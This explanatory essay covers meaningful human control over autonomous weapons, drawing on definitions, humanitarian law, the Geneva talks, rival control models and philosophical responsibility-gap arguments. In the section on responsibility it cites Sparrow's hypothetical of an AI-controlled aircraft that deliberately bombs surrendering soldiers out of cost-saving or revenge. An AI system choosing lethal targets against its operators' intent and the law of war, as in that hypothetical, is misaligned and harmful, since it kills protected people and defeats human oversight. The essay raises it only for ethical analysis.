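# Meaningful human control and the language of ethics in debates on autonomous weapons and cyber operations

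## Autonomous weapons, cyber operations and the law that governs them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have had such guns since about 1980, and for decades hardly anyone objected, because the guns shot at incoming missiles. Better sensors and machine learning now let armed forces use such weapons against more kinds of target, in places where civilians live. Since 2013 governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over how much of an attack a human must control, and many of them want what is best known as "meaningful human control".

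### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do, regardless of what they look like or whether they contain artificial intelligence. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares the main official definitions. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of armed conflict, both refer to weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. The chair of the United Nations expert group on the subject adds "identify". Identifying, selecting and engaging a target are the weapon's critical functions.

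A weapon's classification depends on whether it can perform them alone. At the expert group's last session, in September 2026, the chair stated for the record that neither the designer's purpose nor the weapon's primary function determines this, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. So a manufacturer cannot exclude a weapon from the category by saying it was meant for something else.

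Three weapons show where the line runs. The Reaper is a remotely piloted drone, and nobody counts it as autonomous: a crew on the ground flies it, and it releases no weapon without their command, as the British government told Parliament in 2012 in a statement that Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) reproduces. (Article 36 is a British NGO concerned with weapons law.)

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range. The US Navy developed it, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Once the crew switches it on, it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it hit, without operator input. That makes it autonomous on the functional definition, although it does little more than shoot at objects flying towards the ship.

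The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) explains how it works. A crew can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any target is. The Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. The crew does not know which radar it will hit, when, or whether it will hit one.

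Even with the Harpy, people do much of the selecting. They decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, compile the library and set how close a match must be. The machine then selects the particular radar to strike. Sari concludes that no weapon fully automates either identification or selection, and that the useful question is which tasks people finish before launch and which they hand over. The expert group's chair drew a similar boundary, treating a weapon as autonomous if the attackers name only a class of objects and leave it to find members of that class, but not if they have picked out the particular enemy formation it strikes. Software that only recommends targets to a headquarters also falls outside the definition because it applies no force, though it raises some of the same worries about control.

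The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons now in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. The ICRC also sees a trend towards looser limits on where forces use these weapons and against which targets.

### In, on and out of the loop

People in the field often classify weapons by the human's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, as with the Reaper, the weapon cannot fire until someone approves the attack. With a human *on* the loop, as with a supervised Phalanx, it fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, as is usually the case with a Harpy, it fires and nobody can intervene.

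The labels describe only the human's position in the sequence, not what the human knows, how long they have to decide or whether they could realistically refuse. An operator is in the loop even if they see a marked vehicle on a screen, know nothing else about it and approve the strike because the software recommends it. Article 36 (2015) had this case in mind when it said, in a briefing for British members of parliament, that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". A supervisor on the loop may be in no better position, because they have little real chance to stop the gun when a missile is seconds from the ship. Someone who sends a Harpy on a short flight over open sea, where only enemy warships have radars running, may have a better idea of what will happen than the operator at the screen, despite being out of the loop.

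*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, called the loop "somewhat ambiguous" for this sort of reason. Its list of factors that shape control includes knowledge of the weapon, limits on area and time, and predictability. Labels such as "in the loop" don't specify any of these.

### Three rules and a legal check

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. It imposes duties on states and people, not machines. Three of its rules come up often in debates about these weapons.

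*Distinction* requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. A gunner may fire at an enemy tank but not at the school bus behind it.

*Proportionality* limits attacks on lawful targets. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A lorry carrying a few rifles is a lawful target, but an air force may not flatten a crowded market to destroy it. There is no formula for "excessive", and Article 36 argued in 2013 that this makes the judgement a moral one, not a problem that better software could solve.

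*Precautions in attack* require attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and to spare civilians. A commander who can bomb an arms factory at night, when the workers have gone home, and lose nothing by waiting should not bomb it at noon. Checking the target means checking the particular object. Sari points out that an attacker can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether an object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

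Autonomy first creates difficulties with the last rule, the duty to verify a target. Sari breaks this duty into four tasks: gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide what the object is in law, and confirm that this object is the one about to be struck. A person who has picked the target in advance can finish all four before launch, but nobody launching a Harpy can, because there is not yet a particular radar to confirm. The ICRC nevertheless holds that humans must make the legal assessments before activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out. It proposes strict limits on target type, area and duration, which could make such assessments realistic. Sari replies that this requirement, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. He seems right that the final confirmation cannot come before launch, but it is less clear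 that the ICRC's position requires it to. If the only radars in the area belong to enemy warships, the person launching may already know enough about anything the weapon could hit.

The law also requires a check long before any battle. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which the NGO takes its name, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this *weapons review* itself, and the British government did not publish its reviews when the NGO looked into them in 2013. States outside the protocol do not have this treaty duty. Turkey, one such state, told the expert group in September 2026 that it accepted language on legal reviews only to the extent of its own obligations.

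### Cyber operations

A cyber operation uses computer code to get into, disrupt, alter or damage computer systems or the data on them. An autonomous cyber capability is software that does this without real-time human control, such as a program that moves between machines in a network on its own. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military artificial intelligence list cyber operations alongside autonomous weapons and affirm that humanitarian law covers all means and methods of warfare.

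How international humanitarian law covers cyber operations is less settled. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* reports that the ICRC wants further discussion of how the law protects civilian systems and data against damage in armed conflict. Classification is also a problem. Sari uses "autonomous weapon system" only for platforms that strike with kinetic force, which excludes a malicious program even if it chooses all its targets, although the question of human control arises for both the platforms and the program.

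### The talks in Geneva

The main forum for these debates is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things, and campaigners want one on autonomous weapons. The treaty has 128 parties, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that most others support.

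The parties began with informal meetings. They had held two when Human Rights Watch (2016) described the talks, and a third was due that April. At the end of that year they set up the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, though the ICRC, academics and campaigners also take part. It could discuss the subject and draft texts, but it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 the parties told it to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They could all agree to this task because an "instrument" could be a treaty or something much weaker.

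The group met in formal session for thirty days between 2024 and 2026, according to its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It adopted a non-binding text on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. By then, 76 states supported starting negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines.

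In November 2026 the parties gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty completed by the end of 2026. The group's December 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control".

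### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a complaint about British policy. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence issued a doctrine note on unmanned systems that imagined an aircraft watching an area for a certain type of target and reporting what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. The note said this would be legal, provided the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law, though it expected distinction and proportionality to be very hard for a machine.

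In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 noticed that the two positions did not obviously fit together, and it published *Killer Robots* on 23 April 2013, the day the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London. *Killer Robots* argues that the minister's promise might require very little, because nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters. If setting parameters is enough, every weapon is under human control and the promise excludes nothing. The NGO therefore asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and attached conditions about what the operator knows, does and is accountable for.

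The government's position changed little. In the Commons in June 2013, a minister repeated Lord Astor's promise and added that some defensive systems could already run in an automatic mode, but that a person always set the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Two months earlier, Article 36 had called that form of human control insufficient.

The term "human control" is older than "meaningful human control". A group of experts in Berlin warned of the loss of human control in 2010, and UNIDIR found the term in a US directive of 2012. UNIDIR credits the advocacy group Article 36 with the full phrase, and noticed that by 2014 people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether they wanted control over the attack, the weapon or only the weapon's critical functions.

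The legal scholar Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), finds the ambiguity in the original paper, which uses the phrase both for a duty that attackers owe and for a test of which weapons to ban. That criticism is fair, but he also ties the phrase to the treaty duty to review weapons. This is harder to accept, because the NGO said that existing rules did not explicitly require meaningful human control and wanted a new rule for that reason.

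The term "meaningful human control" caught on before anyone had agreed what "meaningful" meant, which caused much of the later dispute. The term doesn't specify what a person must know and be able to do to have such control over an attack, or whether someone who has it on paper still has it after hours of approving a machine's suggestions under pressure. Opponents of these weapons also call them unethical, which may mean that the weapons offend a moral intuition, will do more harm than good, or break the law. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. By 2013, the American military ethicist George Lucas had lost patience with this talk of ethics and proposed that engineers, soldiers and governments instead agree on standards for design and conduct. It remains to be seen whether such standards can replace moral argument, or whether people will need it again to decide how strict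 the standards should be.

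## What meaningful human control consists of

Anyone who calls for meaningful human control has to say what people must control, who must control it, when and how. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sets out these four questions. Governments that endorse human control answer them differently, and so do the scholars and campaigners who have tried to define it.

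### Control over what, by whom and when

A person can control a weapon, a single attack or a whole operation. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic uses the term to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets. The advocacy group Article 36 uses it to mean control over each attack. The Dutch government has defended a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan the operation. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, even if it spends hours looking for targets while civilians move in and out of the area.

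A legal reason to focus on the single attack is that humanitarian law requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, so people have to make a fresh judgement for each one. But an attack can include many shots at many objects. A 2016 background paper by Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes individual vehicles in a group. If the group sits in a small area that the commander knows about, one judgement may reasonably cover them all. If the vehicles are scattered over a region, the commander knows little about what surrounds each of them, and the law does not specify when a judgement rests on too little knowledge to count. Article 36 fears that armed forces with far-ranging autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack" until one approval covers what used to be a whole operation. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous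 Weapons* (2016), by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, concludes that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new human order, and that an order from the strategic level cannot replace judgement at the tactical level.

Several people have some control over any attack. One commander writes the rules of engagement, another orders the strike and an operator carries it out. Boulanin and colleagues count all of them as users of the weapon, because the law binds everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack. They also insist that early control cannot replace control at the point of use. Engineers can restrict a weapon to radar targets years before a war, but only the people who launch it can find out what lies under its flight path at the time. Not everyone accepts this. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, cites a report that an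 American delegate implied in 2014 that humans would of course control autonomous weapons, since humans program them.

Crootof, a legal scholar, imagines three states that could all sign a declaration in favour of meaningful human control while disagreeing about what it requires. State X requires informed human approval of everything the weapon does. State Y requires only that an operator can watch and veto. State Z considers the original programming sufficient control.

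### What the user must know and be able to do

The definitions can be tested on a single weapon. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition like the Harpy over a ten-by-ten-kilometre area of open sea, where it will search for enemy air-defence radars to attack for thirty minutes and then ditch. The navy has declared an exclusion zone and civilian ships have left it, but enemy warships move in and out. The crew do not know which warship, if any, will have its radar on while the munition is overhead, and they cannot recall the munition after launch.

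Article 36 starts from what the crew need to control such a weapon and names four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that it responds as expected, rarely fails, fails without doing harm, and makes sense to the people who use it. The users need accurate information about the result they want, the weapon, and the place where it will operate. A person must make the decision to launch while that information is still current, and there must be some potential to intervene in time. Finally, the commander must be accountable, and so must those who built the weapon and supplied the information.

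The second element explains why area and time matter. The longer a weapon operates, the more people and objects enter or leave the area unexpectedly, and the commander's goal may also change. A larger area contains more that the commander does not know about. Article 36 concludes that in environments of equal complexity, more area and more time always mean less control. Environments are seldom equally complex, though, and a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

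The crew at sea do fairly well by this standard. They know what is in the munition's library of radar signals, the search box is limited, and their information will be only half an hour old at the end. They cannot intervene, but Article 36 says only that the ability to intervene "may be necessary" for weapons that operate for longer. It is unclear whether they have judged an attack on a *specific* military objective, as Article 36 thinks the law requires. If they knew that a particular flotilla was in the box, the case would resemble that of the group of vehicles. They know only that warships pass through, and Article 36 does not say whether that is enough.

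Roff and Moyes use the same elements but spread them over three layers: before, during and after an attack. Before the war, engineers design and test the munition, officials buy it, and instructors teach crews where it may and may not be used. During hostilities, a commander weighs what this munition will probably do in this box against the risk of unwanted results. If it hits a fishing boat, somebody investigates afterwards. The prospect of an inquiry gives designers a reason not to make the weapon opaque, which would leave the commander unable to predict its behaviour. For Roff and Moyes, "timely" intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process may intervene where a weapon outpaces human reactions. A munition that aborts by itself when it leaves the box could therefore satisfy part of the requirement.

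Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, went about it from the other end and looked at how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, and computers guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre regard this as meaningful human control, and they argued on Just Security that a definition that excludes weapons in uncontroversial use for decades must have missed what is new about autonomy. They arrived at three components:

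- the operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
- developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained the operators, so that control over its use is effective.

The munition at sea probably meets Horowitz and Scharre's requirements. They do not explicitly require that anyone be able to stop a weapon after launch, and the crew have good grounds to think that whatever it hits will be a warship. The weakness of the method is that it treats old practice as a standard. The pilot's shot was uncontroversial, but the pilot may still have had too little control.

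In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and engineers, set a much stricter standard in a statement that Crootof quotes. It requires a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and to be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. There must also be time to deliberate about the target and a way to call the attack off quickly, so a munition that nobody can recall fails the standard even in an empty sea.

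### Limits on the weapon, the place and the interaction

According to Boulanin and colleagues, control consists of any measures that reduce an autonomous weapon's unpredictability or compensate for it. They sort these measures into three kinds.

Limits on the weapon's *parameters* restrict which targets it can attack, where it can go, how long it stays active and how large an explosion it causes. They also include fail-safes, such as self-destruction if it strays from its area. A narrow target profile helps a great deal when the target is a tank, but much less when the law protects some members of a class and not others. A sensor that measures heat, weight or shape cannot detect that a soldier has surrendered or that an ambulance crew has borrowed a military truck.

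Limits on the *environment* apply to the place where the weapon is used rather than to the weapon itself. A navy can declare an exclusion zone, and an army can put up fences and warning signs, as armies already do around anti-vehicle mines. *Human-machine interaction* covers supervision and the ability to veto, abort or take over. The supervisor needs constant awareness of the situation and enough time to act, and a slow link between the supervisor and the weapon reduces control even if both perform perfectly.

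Supervision also takes more people than one might think. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

N<sub>h</sub> is the number of humans, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. One munition with one warhead would need three people, and ten such munitions would need twenty-one. An armed force that buys swarms to save staff would object to this requirement.

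At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC worked through invented but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found no combination of control measures that suited every case. The kinds of control can partly replace each other. If an enemy can jam the communications link, supervision may fail when it is most needed, so the limits on the weapon's parameters have to be tighter from the start. If a ship faces more missiles than a person can follow, the crew have to rely on limits on the targets and the environment. Boulanin and colleagues want all three kinds of control together in most foreseeable cases. For weapons used against people, they think supervision or direct human control is likely to be necessary in all circumstances. They allow one narrow exception to supervision, for weapons aimed at objects, when limits on the weapon and the environment already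 make the user sufficiently certain that no protected person or object is at risk.

The munition over the exclusion zone seems to qualify for that exception. It targets radars, it is limited to a small area and half an hour, and the navy has cleared the area. But a warship has people aboard, and some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender. Whether the exception still applies depends on how strictly one interprets the word "protected".

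### Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded levels

Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, use the reasons people give for wanting human control to derive three roles that a human must always play.

The human's first role is to be a *fail-safe* who catches errors that the machine would not. Machines err differently from people. In adversarial tests, where researchers deliberately try to fool a system, image recognition software mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Amoroso and Tamburrini grant for the sake of argument that a weapon might one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average. They still want a person in a position to notice errors, because the weapon could make a disastrous mistake that any soldier would have spotted.

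The human must also *bear accountability*. A war crime requires intent or knowledge. A commander whose weapon destroys a hospital because of a bizarre perceptual error can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen the error. The manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can say much the same. The human's control must be close enough to the targeting decision that this defence fails.

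Lastly, the human acts as the *moral agent*. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that respect for human dignity requires a person to make decisions about life, limb and property, including the lives of enemy soldiers. This role does not depend on how accurate the machine is.

How much control these roles require depends on the weapon and the situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. They numbered the levels in *Filling the Empty Box*, their shorter 2019 paper. The last column applies the scale to the munition.

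| Level | Division of labour | The radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | The crew pick out a radar and send the munition to it |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses | The munition reports three radars and the crew choose one |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve | The munition proposes one radar and waits for a yes |
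| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a human can stop it | The munition dives unless the crew abort |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks within the mission set at launch | The munition dives and nobody can intervene |

Boulanin and colleagues, who use nearly the same scale, warn that a weapon at L2 or L3 is in effect autonomous if the human approves the software's choice without scrutinizing it. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also want weapons that can explain their choices and crews trained to know the weapons' limits. These measures are partly meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

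"Bridge rules" connect a situation to a level. The "if" part of each rule describes *what* the weapon is for (attack or defence, planned targets or targets of opportunity, people or objects), *where* it operates, and *how* it works, including whether it loiters, learns or moves in a swarm. The "then" part states the level. One of their examples is roughly that if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, then a human must supervise it with the power to override it (L4). This rule covers Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

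Where no rule applies, the default is L1 or L2. States can agree on exceptions, and Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest some for them to consider. L3 may be enough for targets that people chose during planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It may also be enough for attacks on people, or on vehicles with people in them, in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas, because somebody can still check whether the enemy has surrendered. They would allow L4 only for defence against objects. The 2019 paper had accepted L4 for any exclusively defensive weapon, which on its face would have included a sentry gun that shoots people, though the same paper put one such gun at L3. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm counts in favour of L1 or L2.

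Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude L5 unless limits on space and time are so severe that the targeting decision can reliably be traced to a human. A salvo of missiles fired at one identified line of tanks meets this condition, even if the tanks are allocated among the missiles automatically. The British Brimstone missile does not meet it in the mode where it searches a "kill box" for targets, though they call the case borderline. Because the missile cannot loiter, its operator must already believe that the box contains valid targets, but they still see a missing link between the human and the particular vehicle it hits. They also point out that an earlier Brimstone, which had only this autonomous mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

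The munition at sea is at L5 and, unlike the Brimstone, it loiters. If the Brimstone fails the test for meaningful human control, so does the munition, even if the sea is empty. If it had a radio link and a crew who approved each radar as a target, it might qualify for the L3 exception for the high seas, although the loitering would count against it.

The most distinctive part of this model is its default, which would hold every weapon to L1 or L2 until states agree on something looser. The ICRC proposed in 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the others. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is meant to stop governments from exploiting gaps in such a list of prohibitions. They hope the prospect of exceptions will reassure states that own defensive guns. It may worry them instead, because they would need other states' consent to keep using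 weapons they already have, and they can avoid this by not signing.

### The same munition over a town

Now suppose the crew launch the munition for the same half hour over a town of the same size, because an enemy mobile radar is driving around there. The munition can detect the radar's signal but not the school the radar has stopped beside. The crew's assessment of civilian harm before launch may be wrong ten minutes later, and they cannot call the munition back.

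All these definitions count against the launch. Article 36 and Roff and Moyes would find the information too poor and too quickly out of date, in a setting far more complex than the sea. By Horowitz and Scharre's standard, the crew do not know enough to ensure that the strike is lawful. Boulanin and colleagues single out populated areas as places where it is hard to protect civilians by controlling the environment, so other measures are needed. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, the munition was already unacceptable at sea.

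The definitions also differ on what changes would bring the attack under meaningful human control. Giving the crew a live video picture and an abort button would move the munition from L5 to L4. Horowitz and Scharre could accept this if the picture were good enough and the crew knew how to use it. Boulanin and colleagues would ask whether the crew had time to react between the start of the munition's dive and impact, and what would happen if the enemy jammed the link. They would probably also want a smaller box and a shorter flight. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still reject the attack because they reserve L4 for defence against objects. They would require the crew to choose the radar themselves.

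The disagreement is about whether a person must choose the particular target or need only foresee what sort of thing the weapon will hit. Over the town the two requirements nearly coincide, because nobody can foresee the consequences without looking at the particular radar and its surroundings. At sea they differ, because the crew can foresee that the munition will hit a warship or nothing without choosing the ship. Choosing it would add little protection for civilians, since none are there. It would not be hard to hold the commander accountable either, as the result is the one the commander wanted. Amoroso and Tamburrini's case at sea therefore rests mainly on the need for a moral agent, along with the possibility that an enemy crew is trying to surrender. That is a respectable reason, but it concerns what attackers owe to enemy sailors, and people who do not share it have little cause to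 insist on L1 or L2 there.

### Is the phrase empty?

Such disagreements contribute to the most common objection to meaningful human control, that the phrase is too vague to regulate anything. Crootof reports that several states called it "too vague, subjective and unclear" at the 2015 expert meeting. Horowitz and Scharre warned of a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that would seem to resolve the problem while everyone still meant different things by it. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, favours the requirement but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" without further refinement. More detail doesn't remove the vagueness, either. Crootof predicts that states which adopted Horowitz and Scharre's components would argue about what counts as an informed decision, sufficient information or proper training.

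Article 36 replies that critics fixate on the adjective, since "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until somebody specified the control. The African Group made a similar point to the UN expert group, in a statement that ESIL's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required* endorses. It said that the substance and standards matter, not the name. This is true, but it also means that the phrase alone does not establish what control is required.

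Roff and Moyes locate control in the "systems, processes, and doctrines" that surround the weapon before, during and after its use. Part of the suspicion that "meaningful human control" is an empty phrase comes from assuming that control means directly operating the weapon, which would make control of an autonomous weapon a contradiction. An inspector can check many of the measures Roff and Moyes describe, including whether anyone tested the munition against civilian radars, who set the area and the half-hour limit and on what information, and whether the crew's training covers the cases in which they must not launch. A state that cannot answer these questions does not have meaningful control, even if it declares in Geneva that it does.

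This shows that "meaningful human control" has content, but not how much of each element is enough. Roff and Moyes admit that deciding what is sufficient "may be difficult in detailed terms" and will be political. Moving control into procedures is also risky, because an armed force can have excellent manuals and a crew that knows nothing about the town below. Roff and Moyes guard against this by requiring someone to judge each attack at the tactical level. Without that requirement, their position would be hard to distinguish from the Dutch "wider loop".

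Crootof thinks some vagueness in the term "meaningful human control" is useful. States often agree on a broad principle first and work out its meaning later. For example, they all endorsed a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A flexible term is also easier to apply to technology not yet invented. Existing law is no more exact when it prohibits weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate".

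She does want a floor beneath the interpretations, made up of the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions rather than a minimum amount of human control. Nobody may interpret meaningful human control in a way that conflicts with those rules, or give it such priority that civilians lose protection they already have. Suppose a gun could stop a missile heading for a crowded port, but only if it fired before anyone had time to approve. The floor would seem to count against a reading of "control" that required approval anyway. It would also stop a government from excusing an indiscriminate strike on the ground that an officer had approved it.

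State Z, which regards programming as sufficient control, could still meet this floor if its attacks obeyed the existing rules. However control is defined, the floor rules out the launch over the town if the crew cannot take the precautions the law already requires. The launch over the exclusion zone probably complies with those rules, so Crootof's proposal leaves open whether a person should have had to choose the ship.

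## Control as a condition of moral responsibility

If the munition over the exclusion zone hits an enemy warship, the crew got what they wanted and can answer for it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon does something nobody wanted. Philosophers generally think it fair to blame people only for what they had some control over. If autonomous weapons take control away from everybody involved, they will sometimes kill people wrongly when nobody can fairly be blamed. This problem is called the responsibility gap, and it is one of the main reasons philosophers want humans to keep control.

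### The argument for a gap

The name comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004), which is about learning machines in general. Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an owner who uses it accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. If someone burns their house down with a candle, they are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody has enough control, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

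Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns. It films the ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. One day it drives into a hole. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on images it had gathered on Mars, which were never part of the program. Matthias's argument then runs roughly like this:

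1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it operates by, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control what it does.
3. For some of its behaviour, therefore, nobody has the control that responsibility requires.
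4. It would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for that behaviour.

Matthias doesn't think that better engineering would remove the problem, because machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors. He admits in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* a learning lift without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point. That point is hard to set aside for weapons, because somebody always decides to use them.

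In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine does this deliberately, not because of a malfunction or confusion. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners is expensive, or wanted revenge for other robots. A human who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

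Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe the enemy this as a minimum of respect. Without it, rules such as distinction would apply to nobody and prosecutors would have nobody to charge. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical. He then considers who could be held responsible for the bombing.

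The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, the people who use it anyway take on the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may do things that the programmers did not encourage and could not predict. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for such actions to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

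The commander looks like a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow agrees that accepting this risk is enough to make the commander responsible when a weapon is merely unpredictable. He thinks it is not enough when the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what it does without determining it.

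That leaves the *machine*. To hold someone responsible is to treat them as a fit object of punishment, and Sparrow thinks that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way we can take seriously. We could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but it's hard to believe that it would suffer. If it did, it would be a moral person, and we should mind its death in battle as much as a soldier's. (Matthias later looked for a weaker kind of responsibility for machines. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, proposes criteria for holding them responsible in a purely legal sense.)

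Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them and too little for us to punish them. An army could still blame the commander, but Sparrow considers this unfair. He concludes that using these weapons is unethical because it wrongs either their victims or the commander. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) distinguishes this objection in principle from worries about proliferation or abuse by governments. He rejects the objection in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*.

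The argument does not cover every autonomous weapon. Sparrow says that existing ones are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so the Phalanx and the Harpy create no responsibility gap of this kind. A weapon that fails to recognise a white flag is also closer to a stray shell than to a robot seeking revenge. Even for that robot, the claim that it would be unfair to blame the commander is doubtful. Someone who gives a child a rifle and sends them into a village doesn't choose the victims, but few of us would find it unfair to blame that person for the killings.

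### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what kind of control would prevent a gap in responsibility. They start from the theory of "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998 to explain when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. The theory is *compatibilist*, meaning that it holds people can be responsible even if prior causes explain everything they do. On this view, responsibility requires only the right sort of process, and part of that process can run through a machine. If responsibility instead required a special human power to escape prior causes, people might not be responsible for any decision they handed to a machine.

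Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions for moral responsibility. The first is that the process that leads to an action must be *moderately responsive to reasons*, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would get the person to act differently. An agoraphobic fails this condition if he sees someone in need on the street and recognises the reason to help, but cannot make himself go out.

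The process must also be the person's own. They have to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it, and they need good grounds for believing this. A brainwashed person does not meet this condition. If someone settles an important matter by tossing a coin, the process is still their own, because they know that the coin is random and cannot blame it afterwards.

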